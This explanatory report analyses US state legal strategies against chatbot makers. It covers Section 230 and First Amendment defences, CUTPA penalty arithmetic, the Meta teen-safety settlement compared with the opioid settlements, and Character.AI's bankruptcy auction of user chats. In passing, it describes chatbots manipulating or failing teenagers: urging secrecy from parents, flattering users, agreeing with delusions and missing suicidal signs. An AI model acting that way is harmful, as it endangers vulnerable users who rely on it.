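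The obvious creator of a chatbot's message is the company whose model writes it, as Kentucky argues. A company could argue that its model only remixes its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot why section 230 doesn't protect the new tech* replies that this defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that a false statement appeared nowhere before the chatbot produced it. The same reasoning would apply to a message urging a particular teenager not to tell his parents something, since nobody could have written that message before he described his situation.

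Character.AI is a slightly harder case because users create many of its characters, as the Kentucky Attorney General acknowledges. A user might write the instructions for an abusive boyfriend character, and the company's model would then write the abuse. Goldman has suggested that the law may come to treat users and models as "some kind of co-creators", according to Reason. But because the statute includes the words "in part", the company can lose its protection even if a user shares responsibility.

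As of August 2026, no court had settled the question, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). The closest rulings concern other uses of AI. In March, a federal judge in California allowed *Bouck v. Meta* to continue on the theory that Meta's use of generative AI to enhance advertisements could make it partly the creator of unlawful ads. By contrast, the same court had found in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts.

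The judge in *Bouck* assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and the decision does not bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. It still fits a wider pattern described in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), in which courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 in generative AI cases before the facts are established.

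States have also made progress against social media companies, which have a stronger Section 230 defence than chatbot makers because their users write the posts. In February a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from the state's claims about addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). In August a New Mexico judge held that Section 230 did not cover Meta's product design, algorithms and engagement features. If those rulings stand, a chatbot maker will find it hard to argue that the law covers the design of a system that writes its own replies.

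The two defences are also in tension, because a company using the First Amendment benefits from saying that a chatbot's answers are the company's own expression, but to use Section 230 it has to say that they came from somebody else. In a second article on the subject, Crowell & Moring warned that a company whose AI generates new content from users' material might lose both protections.

Neither defence helps much against a claim about the company's own promises. OpenAI wrote its statements about safety testing, so they are not content supplied by others.

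### How a CUTPA penalty would add up

CUTPA's limit of $5,000 for each wilful violation gives a simple formula:

Maximum penalty = $5,000 × number of wilful violations

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Suppose a chatbot maker published four false statements about safety. While the statements were online, 50,000 Connecticut residents each had 40 conversations with the chatbot, or 2 million in total. The chatbot gave a seriously harmful reply in 1% of those conversations, or 20,000.

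| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | 4 | $20,000 |
| A user | 50,000 | $250 million |
| A harmful conversation | 20,000 | $100 million |
| Any conversation | 2,000,000 | $10 billion |

The same conduct could therefore cost the company less than one engineer's monthly salary or more than most companies are worth. The right unit for counting violations depends partly on the claim. For deception, a court could count the statements or the people they reached. For unfairness, counting harmful conversations would make more sense, because the chatbot's replies are the practice that injures people. There seems to be little reason to count every conversation, since most would be harmless.

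A California case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, shows how many violations a court can find. The state accused the company of hiding the implant's risks from doctors and patients. In 2020 the trial judge found 275,195 violations, counting each misleading brochure, instruction leaflet or similar communication separately. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to about $344 million. An appeals court cut it to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what company representatives said in some of the conversations the judge had counted.

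The judge in that case set the penalty at half of the $2,500 maximum, and a Connecticut judge could likewise stay well below the limit. At $1,250 per user, the penalty in the illustration would fall from $250 million to $62.5 million. A company could also argue that the largest totals violate the Constitution's ban on excessive fines.

The reduction on appeal is a warning for chatbot cases. A state that wants to count conversations will need records showing what the chatbot wrote in them. Counting users is simpler, but the state would probably have to show that the company's claims reached them, for example because everyone saw a safety message when signing up.

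### Which claims carry over best

Of the claims used in the opioid cases, deception about safety and testing works best against a chatbot maker. This claim avoids the hardest questions about causation, and a company has no good federal defence for false statements in its own marketing. It is strongest where the company made a specific promise that internal records can contradict.

Unfairness claims come next. They cover harmful designs that a company never lied about, but the state needs better evidence of injury and may face a serious free speech defence if it objects to what the chatbot writes. Claims about missing age checks or ignored warnings should be safer than claims about a chatbot's tone.

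Product liability claims have done better against Character.AI than they usually did against opioid makers, but this is based on one preliminary ruling in a lawsuit brought by a family. Most attorneys general treat product liability as a secondary claim.

Public nuisance is the weakest claim for obtaining money for harm to chatbot users, at least outside states such as California that interpret it broadly. That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to repeat the opioid settlements, because nuisance was the claim that tied the payments to the cost of repairing the damage. A penalty for deception could be very large, but the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA) does not require the state to spend it on the people who were harmed.

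## What the Meta settlement shows about money and product changes

The states' case against Meta suggests one way around that problem. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) lists the three main allegations as deception, unfair practices and the illegal collection of children's data. Public nuisance is not among them, but Meta still agreed that much of the settlement money would go towards repairing harm to young people. The case is also the closest completed test of the opioid method on a technology company.

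### From investigation to trial

In 2021, nearly every attorney general in the country began jointly investigating how social media companies designed and promoted their platforms for children, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court in California. The states alleged that Meta knowingly built features that encouraged "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use", including "like" counts and algorithms that kept users on the platform, as Fortune's *A bipartisan coalition of 33 attorneys general is suing Meta* (2023) reported.

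New Mexico sued separately that December and won before the others settled. It relied on its consumer protection statute and public nuisance law, alleging that Meta's design and deceptive statements had exposed children to sexual exploitation and other harms. The first phase of the trial ended in a $375 million verdict. In August 2026 the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to abate harm to young people. The New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total at $942 million, including five years of mitigation. A state can therefore use public nuisance law to win abatement money from a technology company, at least in a trial court.

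Individuals also sued. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. YouTube settled another young user's case in June, shortly before a second trial, according to Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026).

The states' own bellwether trial opened in Oakland, California, in mid-August. Calvert reports that the four states presenting the case wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties. Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at Meta, testified in the first week. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was due to testify later, but Meta settled before he did, denying the allegations.

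The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, so the trial did not start the talks, but it probably helped to finish them. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, credited the evidence emerging in court and a bill pending in California. Meta had also spent about $2 billion on its legal challenges in the second quarter alone.

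### What Meta agreed to pay

Meta must pay the states $12.19 billion over ten years. The total rises to $17.1 billion if its competitors accept comparable safety terms and pay comparable amounts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on 26 August, the day the parties announced it, and it took effect the next day. It covers 47 states (all but Florida, New Mexico and Texas), the District of Columbia and three territories.

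The reported $18 billion total includes a separate deal with Texas worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The Texas deal is also why The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026) lists one more state than the judgment covers. An Australian site's headline for a New York Times article gives the total as $23.8 billion, presumably in Australian dollars.

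Sources also differ on how much of the money depends on competitors. The maximum minus the guaranteed payments is $4.91 billion, but Meta says it is holding back $5.3 billion, according to *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026). Meta's figure plus the guaranteed payments would total almost $17.5 billion, so the lower figure fits the announced maximum better.

The sources also differ on which competitors count. Tong's announcement names TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, while Calvert mentions only TikTok and YouTube. All three seem to count, since WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that the settlement identifies Snap, Snapchat's owner, as a "core" member of the industry alongside the other two. The shorter list probably comes from Meta's publicity, because the company addressed its open letter calling for industry-wide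 rules only to TikTok and YouTube.

A competitor can meet the safety condition by signing a similar settlement, becoming subject to a law with equivalent requirements, or complying voluntarily and letting someone verify it. A new law could therefore help trigger part of Meta's payments, which gives attorneys general a financial reason to support legislation as well as lawsuits.

Connecticut will receive up to $265.4 million. Tong's office did not announce a minimum, but if the state's share of the guaranteed money is the same as its share of the maximum, it will receive about $189 million:

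$265.4 million × (12.19 ÷ 17.1) ≈ $189 million

That would average about $19 million a year. Tong's office says at least half of the money must go towards repairing the harm social media has done to young people, for example through mental health support, after-school programmes and phone-free schools. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), California's share is "earmarked" for similar purposes, but the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it.

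The payment also settles a Connecticut-led investigation into how Meta shared Facebook users' information with outside firms such as Cambridge Analytica before the 2016 election. Part of the $17.1 billion therefore resolves a dispute unrelated to children's mental health.

### What must change on Instagram and Facebook

Users under 18 will have a combined limit of two hours a day on the two apps, with pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. They will not be able to use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Tong's office calls the two-hour limit a "hard cap", but California says a parent can lift both restrictions, so they are better understood as defaults that a teenager cannot change alone.

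Meta must also turn off notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes on teenagers' posts and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that does not use their personal data to select posts. Meta must respond to 90% of their reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. A separate order bars the company from making misleading statements about its safety features.

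The age checks will take longest to introduce. Within a year, Meta must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart, and meet set levels of accuracy. Most of the other protections depend on these checks, because a 14-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult gets none of them.

The two-hour limit lasts five years, so without a deal covering Meta's competitors, a child who turns 13 in 2032 will have no guaranteed daily limit on Instagram. If the competitors join, the limit falls to one hour and lasts ten years, and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Connecticut describes the lower limit as one hour on each platform, in which case a teenager who uses two could still spend two hours a day on them. All of Meta's obligations end after ten years.

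#### The auditor

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents, question staff and take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

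The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that this would leave parents unable to judge Instagram's safety for themselves. The confidentiality is a weakness, because the public learned a lot from records like the ones McKinsey and Publicis had to publish about their opioid work.

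Béjar wanted the settlement to require measurable reductions in harm, as judged by someone other than Meta. An auditor could confirm that the app closes at midnight for every teenager without learning whether any of them sleep better or switch to TikTok.

### Progress by December 2026

It is too early to judge whether Meta has complied. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta* says that the main protections for teenagers' accounts will arrive over four to six months, or roughly late December to late February. The deadline for the age checks is August 2027. No results from the auditor appear to be public.

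The competitors have made deals, but these don't clearly trigger Meta's extra payments. In September TikTok settled with Alabama and agreed to usage limits and age verification, according to Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal*. Alabama receives $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Keller (2026) found in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that some of TikTok's product terms copy Meta's word for word.

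In late November, YouTube was close to a settlement with school districts, rather than states, that included about $3 billion and safeguards for teenagers. The deal depends on most of the districts joining and will probably take a few months to complete, according to Deccan Chronicle's *YouTube Nears $3 Billion Settlement With US School Districts Over Addiction Claims* (2026). Snap does not appear to have announced a comparable deal with the states.

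### How the deal compares with the opioid settlements

Tong's office calls the Meta agreement the largest state settlement with a single defendant in history. The table compares it with the two opioid agreements that Connecticut helped negotiate. The yearly averages for the opioid companies are based on the maximum they could pay.

| | Meta | Three opioid distributors | Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
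| Total | $12.19 billion, rising to $17.1 billion | Up to $21 billion, an average of $7 billion each | Up to $5 billion |
| Payment period | 10 years | 18 years | No more than 9 years |
| Average per company per year | $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion | About $390 million | About $560 million |
| Reserved spending | At least half for harm to young people, according to Connecticut | At least 85% for the opioid crisis | At least 85% for the opioid crisis |
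| Main conduct terms | Limit teenagers' use, check ages, accept an auditor | Share shipment data, detect suspicious orders | Stop making, selling and promoting opioids |

Even without the contingent money, Meta will pay slightly more each year than the three opioid distributors combined. But the states reserved a smaller share of Meta's money than of the opioid money for repairing the harm, which matters because some governments have spent opioid money loosely even under the stricter rule.

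The product terms are the biggest improvement on the opioid deals. Johnson & Johnson had already left the opioid business, but Meta has to change a product it still sells, for every teenager who uses it in the United States. This is good evidence that state lawsuits can at least get a technology company to promise to change its product.

Meta's settlement gives it less protection from further lawsuits than the opioid distributors got from theirs, because Meta still faces claims from school districts as well as individuals. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expects Meta to fail in its attempt to "stop the bleeding" from those cases.

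#### Was Tong right about a bigger battle?

The settlement came six months after Reuters reported Tong's comparison with opioids, and it supports only part of that comparison. Meta's payment is bigger than any single opioid company's, and the states got it less than three years after suing. But the opioid total is much larger. The maximum payments from Meta's deals with the states, the New Mexico judgment, TikTok's deal with Alabama and YouTube's planned settlement with schools add up to a little over $22 billion, about 38% of the $58.58 billion in opioid settlements. If YouTube and TikTok also paid the states $5.3 billion each, the amount Calvert says Meta's deal calls for them to pay, the total would be only about $33 billion.

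Tong may well be right if "bigger" meant the number of children affected, since most American teenagers use social media. The opioid crisis has caused far more deaths. All the money in this comparison comes from social media companies, so Meta's settlement makes Tong's prediction look more reasonable for them but provides little evidence about chatbots.

### Objections to the settlement

#### The payment is too small

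Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. At that rate, it takes in the settlement's $17.1 billion in about 31 days, and it has ten years to pay. The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, less than Meta spent on its legal challenges in one quarter.

Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the national settlement weaker than what New Mexico had won. He is right about the money. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so its $942 million comes to roughly $440 per resident. Connecticut, with about 3.7 million, will get at most $72 per resident. At New Mexico's rate, Meta would owe around $150 billion nationwide.

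The states' best reply is that Meta would have fought awards of that size for years and might have won some of the appeals. They can also point to the product changes, which start within months. The trade is fair if those changes work, but otherwise the states will have accepted a small fraction of what they asked for and gained little else.

#### Age checks threaten privacy

To identify teenagers, Meta has to check everyone, including adults who would prefer to stay anonymous. The Massachusetts Attorney General answers that users will not have to provide government identification or other sensitive information.

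This deals with the risk that someone steals a database of passports. But a company that can't ask for documents will probably estimate age by analysing more of what people post, whom they know and how they behave. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, also asked how Meta would handle people it misclassified. An adult whom the system takes for 16 will need to prove their age, and an identity document is the obvious way to do it.

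#### A legislature could not impose these terms

Some critics argue that parts of the deal would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. Judges have already blocked a time limit in Virginia, so the objection has some merit. In these critics' view, attorneys general are using the threat of enormous penalties to get rules their legislatures could not lawfully pass.

The usual reply is that Meta agreed to the settlement, and companies can give up rights when they settle. Meta also had good lawyers and more than two years to negotiate. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, goes further, saying Meta has admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design. That seems too strong, because Meta admitted no wrongdoing and its consent does not bind a court considering another company's objections.

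The reply also leaves out teenagers, who have free speech rights and did not agree to the settlement. A 17-year-old who organises a protest on Instagram may lose access at midnight because of it. The restriction is milder because a parent can restore access, but not every parent will.

#### The first company to settle gets an advantage

Calvert mentions the charge of "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that a company has used a lawsuit to shape its industry's rules. Meta chose terms it could accept, and the states will receive billions more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept them too. Keller calls this extra money a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and could find no precedent for it.

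The opioid distributors paid states to persuade other plaintiffs to stop suing, whereas Meta is paying them to get other defendants to settle. Meta's payments give an attorney general a financial reason to pursue TikTok even if the evidence against it is weaker, and to prefer Meta's terms even if different terms would suit TikTok's product better.

Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, argues that an industry-wide solution is necessary because teenagers "move fluidly across dozens of apps". This is a good point, since a two-hour limit on Instagram achieves little if a child then switches to TikTok. The states were also already investigating or suing Meta's competitors. But they could have pursued an industry-wide solution without taking a payment from Meta for it. Another clause adds to Meta's advantage. If a settling state gives a competitor more favourable terms for comparable claims,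 it must give Meta the same treatment.

### Which terms could apply to a chatbot

King said the settlement put AI developers on notice that they would not have five to seven years to work out how to protect children. Some of the settlement's terms would need little change to apply to AI developers. An order against misleading statements about safety is the easiest to transfer, and it matches the states' best legal claim. Age checks would also carry over. OpenAI already estimates users' ages, and a required level of accuracy would give the states a specific standard to enforce.

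An outside auditor could be even more useful for a chatbot than for Instagram, because researchers can already see many Instagram posts but chatbot conversations are private. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could measure how often ChatGPT missed signs of suicidal thinking or agreed with a delusion. The states would need strict rules to protect users' privacy, perhaps limiting the auditor to samples with names removed.

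Time limits are a poorer fit for ChatGPT. A two-hour cap would affect only its heaviest teenage users, who may be the most at risk, but some will be using it to finish an essay. A night block is harder to judge because it could interrupt a conversation that was making a teenager's delusions worse or one that was directing the teenager to a crisis line.

The six-hour deadline could work for complaints about an abusive character on Character.AI, but it would be far too slow for a user who was planning suicide that evening. Hiding like counts and banning filters have no real equivalent in an ordinary chatbot.

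The Meta settlement has few terms that states could reuse for sycophancy, because most of what appears on Instagram comes from other users, while a chatbot's flattery comes from the company's own model. States would have to negotiate new terms. They could adapt the idea behind Meta's age checks and set a maximum failure rate. For example, they could require a chatbot to offer crisis help in at least 95% of the test conversations where clinicians think it should. Judging by Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT's teenage version would have failed that requirement.

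OpenAI might well ask for a clause like Meta's on competitors, since it has already told the states it wants policies for the whole industry. Such a clause would be harder to write for chatbots. Meta's settlement names the three companies that matter most and sets a threshold for newcomers of at least 5 million teenage users spending at least 30 minutes a day. Chatbots have many more makers, and some release models that anyone, including a teenager, can download and run at home without any of the limits OpenAI and its competitors had accepted.

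## What states can recover from a bankrupt company

A state can rely on a ten-year payment plan like Meta's only if the company is likely to last ten years. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months after Kentucky sued it. Purdue also went bankrupt while the states were suing it, but most of the money in the eventual settlement came from its billionaire owners.

### What Chapter 11 does to a state's case

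Chapter 11 is the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company reorganise or sell its assets while most claims against it are on hold. This hold, called the automatic stay, begins as soon as the company files. It stops the first creditor to win in court from taking everything. Both a landlord owed rent and a family suing over a child's death have to wait.

Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but there is an exception for suits that states bring under their police power, the authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. An attorney general can start or continue a consumer protection suit against a bankrupt company and enforce an injunction, and a court can decide how much the company owes in penalties. The exception does not cover collecting that money, so the state usually has to file a claim with the bankruptcy court and wait alongside the other creditors.

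Suppose a company has $30 million left after paying its secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. It owes $80 million to ordinary creditors, such as suppliers and injured users, and a $20 million penalty to a state. If these claims rank equally, each creditor gets 30 cents on the dollar and the state collects $6 million. Under Chapter 7, the procedure for liquidating a company, a penalty that does not compensate anyone for a financial loss ranks behind the ordinary claims, so the state would get nothing.

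The ranking is less rigid in Chapter 11, but a state still has good reason to seek refunds for consumers as well as penalties. Any penalty it collects may leave less for the families.

Even when the police power exception applies, a bankruptcy judge can issue a separate injunction pausing a government's lawsuit if it threatens the reorganisation, as happened to the states suing Purdue.

### Purdue and the Sacklers

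Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits over its marketing of OxyContin. Within a month Judge Robert Drain paused the states' suits against the company and the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy. He extended the pause repeatedly while the two sides negotiated.

The Sackler family had taken about $11 billion out of Purdue in the years before the bankruptcy. Under the first plan, in 2021, they would have paid about $4.3 billion over nine years. In return, the plan would have ended civil opioid claims against them, including claims by people and states that had not agreed to it.

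Connecticut objected that a bankruptcy judge had no authority to take away an attorney general's power to enforce consumer protection laws, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Objects to Purdue Bankruptcy Plan*. Tong's office also complained that the Sacklers would be richer after nine years of payments than before. That was plausible, because a 5% return on $11 billion would be $550 million a year, more than the average annual payment of about $480 million. But the family said that much of the money had gone to taxes, so it may have had less to invest.

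Drain approved the plan that September, and Connecticut and the federal Justice Department both appealed. "The Sacklers are not bankrupt," Tong said in a statement quoted by Connecticut Public (2021). Another judge overturned the approval in December. The Sacklers then raised their offer to as much as $6 billion, and in March 2022 Connecticut and the other holdout states dropped their opposition.

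The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, continued to challenge Purdue's bankruptcy plan. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy plan cannot release people who are not bankrupt from claims against them unless the claimants consent. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that the Sacklers wanted much the same protection as a bankrupt debtor without filing for bankruptcy or giving up nearly all their assets.

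Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in his dissent that the ruling would destroy a deal that most voting creditors had supported. Victims might get nothing if their suits against the family failed, or if the first plaintiffs to win took most of the money.

The Connecticut Attorney General's Office later attributed the decision to a challenge by Connecticut and other states. That slightly overstates the states' role, because Connecticut had already settled by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

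Kavanaugh's fear did not come true for the states. In 2025 they reached the $7.4 billion settlement that took effect on 1 May 2026. The Sacklers will pay up to $6.5 billion of it over 15 years. Purdue has dissolved, and Knoa Pharma, a new company owned by an independent foundation, has taken over its business. Creditors who refuse to release the Sacklers can still sue them.

The family will therefore pay about 50% more than under the first plan. The average annual payment is lower, at about $430 million, although the new schedule puts more of the money in the early years. The settlement also took effect more than four and a half years after Drain approved the first plan, so holding out got the states more money but made people who needed treatment wait for it.

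### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed its high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits probably contributed to the company's failure, but a chatbot with millions of users is also expensive to run.

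Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Its offer made Disney a "stalking horse", an opening bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. The company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After such a sale, people with old claims against the company generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyer.

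#### The states' objections

On 14 October, 40 attorneys general, including Tong, filed a notice reserving their right to challenge any sale. They pointed out that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The notice also set out nine conditions for handling users' data, but Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract for selling the rest of the business included none of them.

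In late October, 32 states also complained that the bidding rules shut out offers that would leave more money for creditors than Disney's (Rijo, 2026, *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney*). An offer as low as $15.2 million could have left creditors with more than Disney's $20 million offer, perhaps because Disney had already prepaid part of it.

As creditors, the states benefited from a higher sale price, but the privacy conditions they wanted could make the business worth less to a buyer.

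In November the coalition objected to the Disney licence and then to a second sale, which covered nearly everything else Character.AI owned. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was set up in Delaware on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's debts, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

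The second sale included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company had linked the chats to IP addresses and, for some users, internal risk scores. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete a user's data on request. Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private* quotes Tong accusing the company of trying to "abuse the bankruptcy process" to sell records it had promised not to sell.

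The privacy policy did contain the words "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". A company could argue that transferring accounts with a working service is different from selling a list of users to advertisers. That argument would be more convincing if the contract had required the buyer to keep the policy's promises.

If a bankruptcy sale would breach the company's privacy policy, an independent ombudsman advises the judge, who must also consider whether the sale would break other laws. The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction, according to the list of filings in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

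Character.AI also asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Judge Brendan Shannon let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding only if the company named the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

#### The auction

On 2 December the company announced the auction results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence, along with "certain Company claims", for $20 million. Shannon was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, and the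 company hoped to complete them around the end of the month.

The company also said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs. This had been one of the states' main demands. The cash offer still rose to almost two and a half times the opening bid, so excluding the children's data didn't ruin the sale. Nobody knows how much more a buyer would have paid with that data included.

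The exclusion has two gaps. The chats of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult may be transferred with the adult accounts. Smirks and Pangs is also buying the AI models, which the company says it trains on users' conversations. Jones argues that deleting a chat does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from it. The states had asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing Federal Trade Commission orders that required two companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained information. One of them, WW International, had collected children's data through a weight-loss programme.

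If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales will bring in about $44.7 million before lawyers' fees and other costs. That is less than the company's reported debts, even before adding any penalties the states might win. The table compares the two bankruptcies.

| | Purdue | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | September 2019 | 12 October 2026 |
| Main source of money | The Sacklers' fortune | Sale of the platform and a technology licence |
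| Amount | $7.4 billion | Bids of more than $52 million |
| States' main objection | Releasing the owners from lawsuits | Selling users' private data without safeguards |
| Status in early December 2026 | Settlement in effect | Sales awaiting court approval |

Purdue's settlement is about 140 times as large as the bids for Character.AI. Selling Character.AI's most sensitive asset would also have repeated part of the harm the states complained about, whereas the Sacklers' money could pay for treatment without hurting anyone.

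### Could states reach the founders or Google?

In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and hire back its two founders. Much of that money went to shareholders. As with Purdue, most of the wealth had left the company before it went bankrupt.

Kentucky has sued the founders along with the company. Chapter 11 does not normally stop a case against people who have not filed for bankruptcy themselves, although a judge may pause one temporarily, as happened in Purdue's case. After *Harrington*, a bankruptcy plan cannot permanently release the founders from Kentucky's claims unless the state agrees.

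No attorney general appears to have sued Google over Character.AI. The Florida judge in Megan Garcia's case allowed a claim against Google for allegedly supplying technology, but a state suing Google for deception would have to show that Google itself misled consumers or knowingly helped Character.AI mislead them.

The other possible route is through the bankruptcy estate, which consists of the company's assets and legal claims. The estate can sometimes recover earlier payments if the company got too little in return and was insolvent or left with too little money to operate. Federal law generally covers only payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and the Google deal happened about 26 months before it. State laws often allow four years, so the estate might still have time to challenge the payments to shareholders. It would probably struggle, because Character.AI had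 just received a huge sum and kept operating for two more years.

Any such claim would belong to the estate, so the company could sell or settle it. Disney's purchase includes "certain Company claims," which the company did not identify in its announcement. They may have nothing to do with Google, but the states should find out before the sale goes through.

States should also read any releases closely. In 2025 Connecticut objected to another company's bankruptcy plan, arguing that it defined the estate's claims so broadly that they included virtually all the states' own claims against Carrier, which had not filed for bankruptcy. If a court accepted such a definition, a plan could release an outside company without the consent that *Harrington* requires.

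### Suing a company that can pay

In December 2025, the attorneys general sent a letter about chatbots to 13 companies, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office. The recipients ranged from Apple, Google and Microsoft to small makers of companion apps such as Chai AI and Nomi AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made more than $100 billion in profit in 2024. At that rate, Alphabet takes under five hours to earn as much as the winning bids for Character.AI.

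OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge. It has raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, but it lost billions in 2025. It could probably afford a large settlement now, but states would take a risk by letting it pay over 18 years, as the opioid distributors are doing. They could ask for more up front or for a third-party guarantee.

A solvent company can offer states cooperation as well as money. In September 2025 Bonta said OpenAI had put "some of their top people in a room with us", including Sam Altman, to discuss children's safety, Insurance Journal reported. OpenAI had a particular reason to cooperate because it wanted to restructure its business. California and Delaware had warned that the plan was subject to their review, according to Singer, Stempson and colleagues in *Too Much Chatter?*. A bankrupt company's managers can promise much less, since the product may soon belong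 to someone else.

When a company has little money, a state should therefore focus more on getting an early court order on the company's conduct than on the size of the penalty. If a court had ordered Character.AI in the spring of 2026 to delete children's chats, there would have been none to offer for sale in November. The police power exception also lets a state keep seeking such an order after the company files for bankruptcy.

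A company that buys a platform free of old claims still has to obey the law. If the sale closes on 31 December as planned, Smirks and Pangs will be running Character.AI when Connecticut's chatbot rules take effect the next day, and will have to follow them.

States have a financial incentive to sue the richest companies, which may not have the most dangerous products. A small companion app with no age checks could do more harm per user than ChatGPT, and its maker could have almost no money to pay a judgment. Suing that maker could still be worthwhile if the state wins an injunction, but the lawsuit won't fund any treatment.
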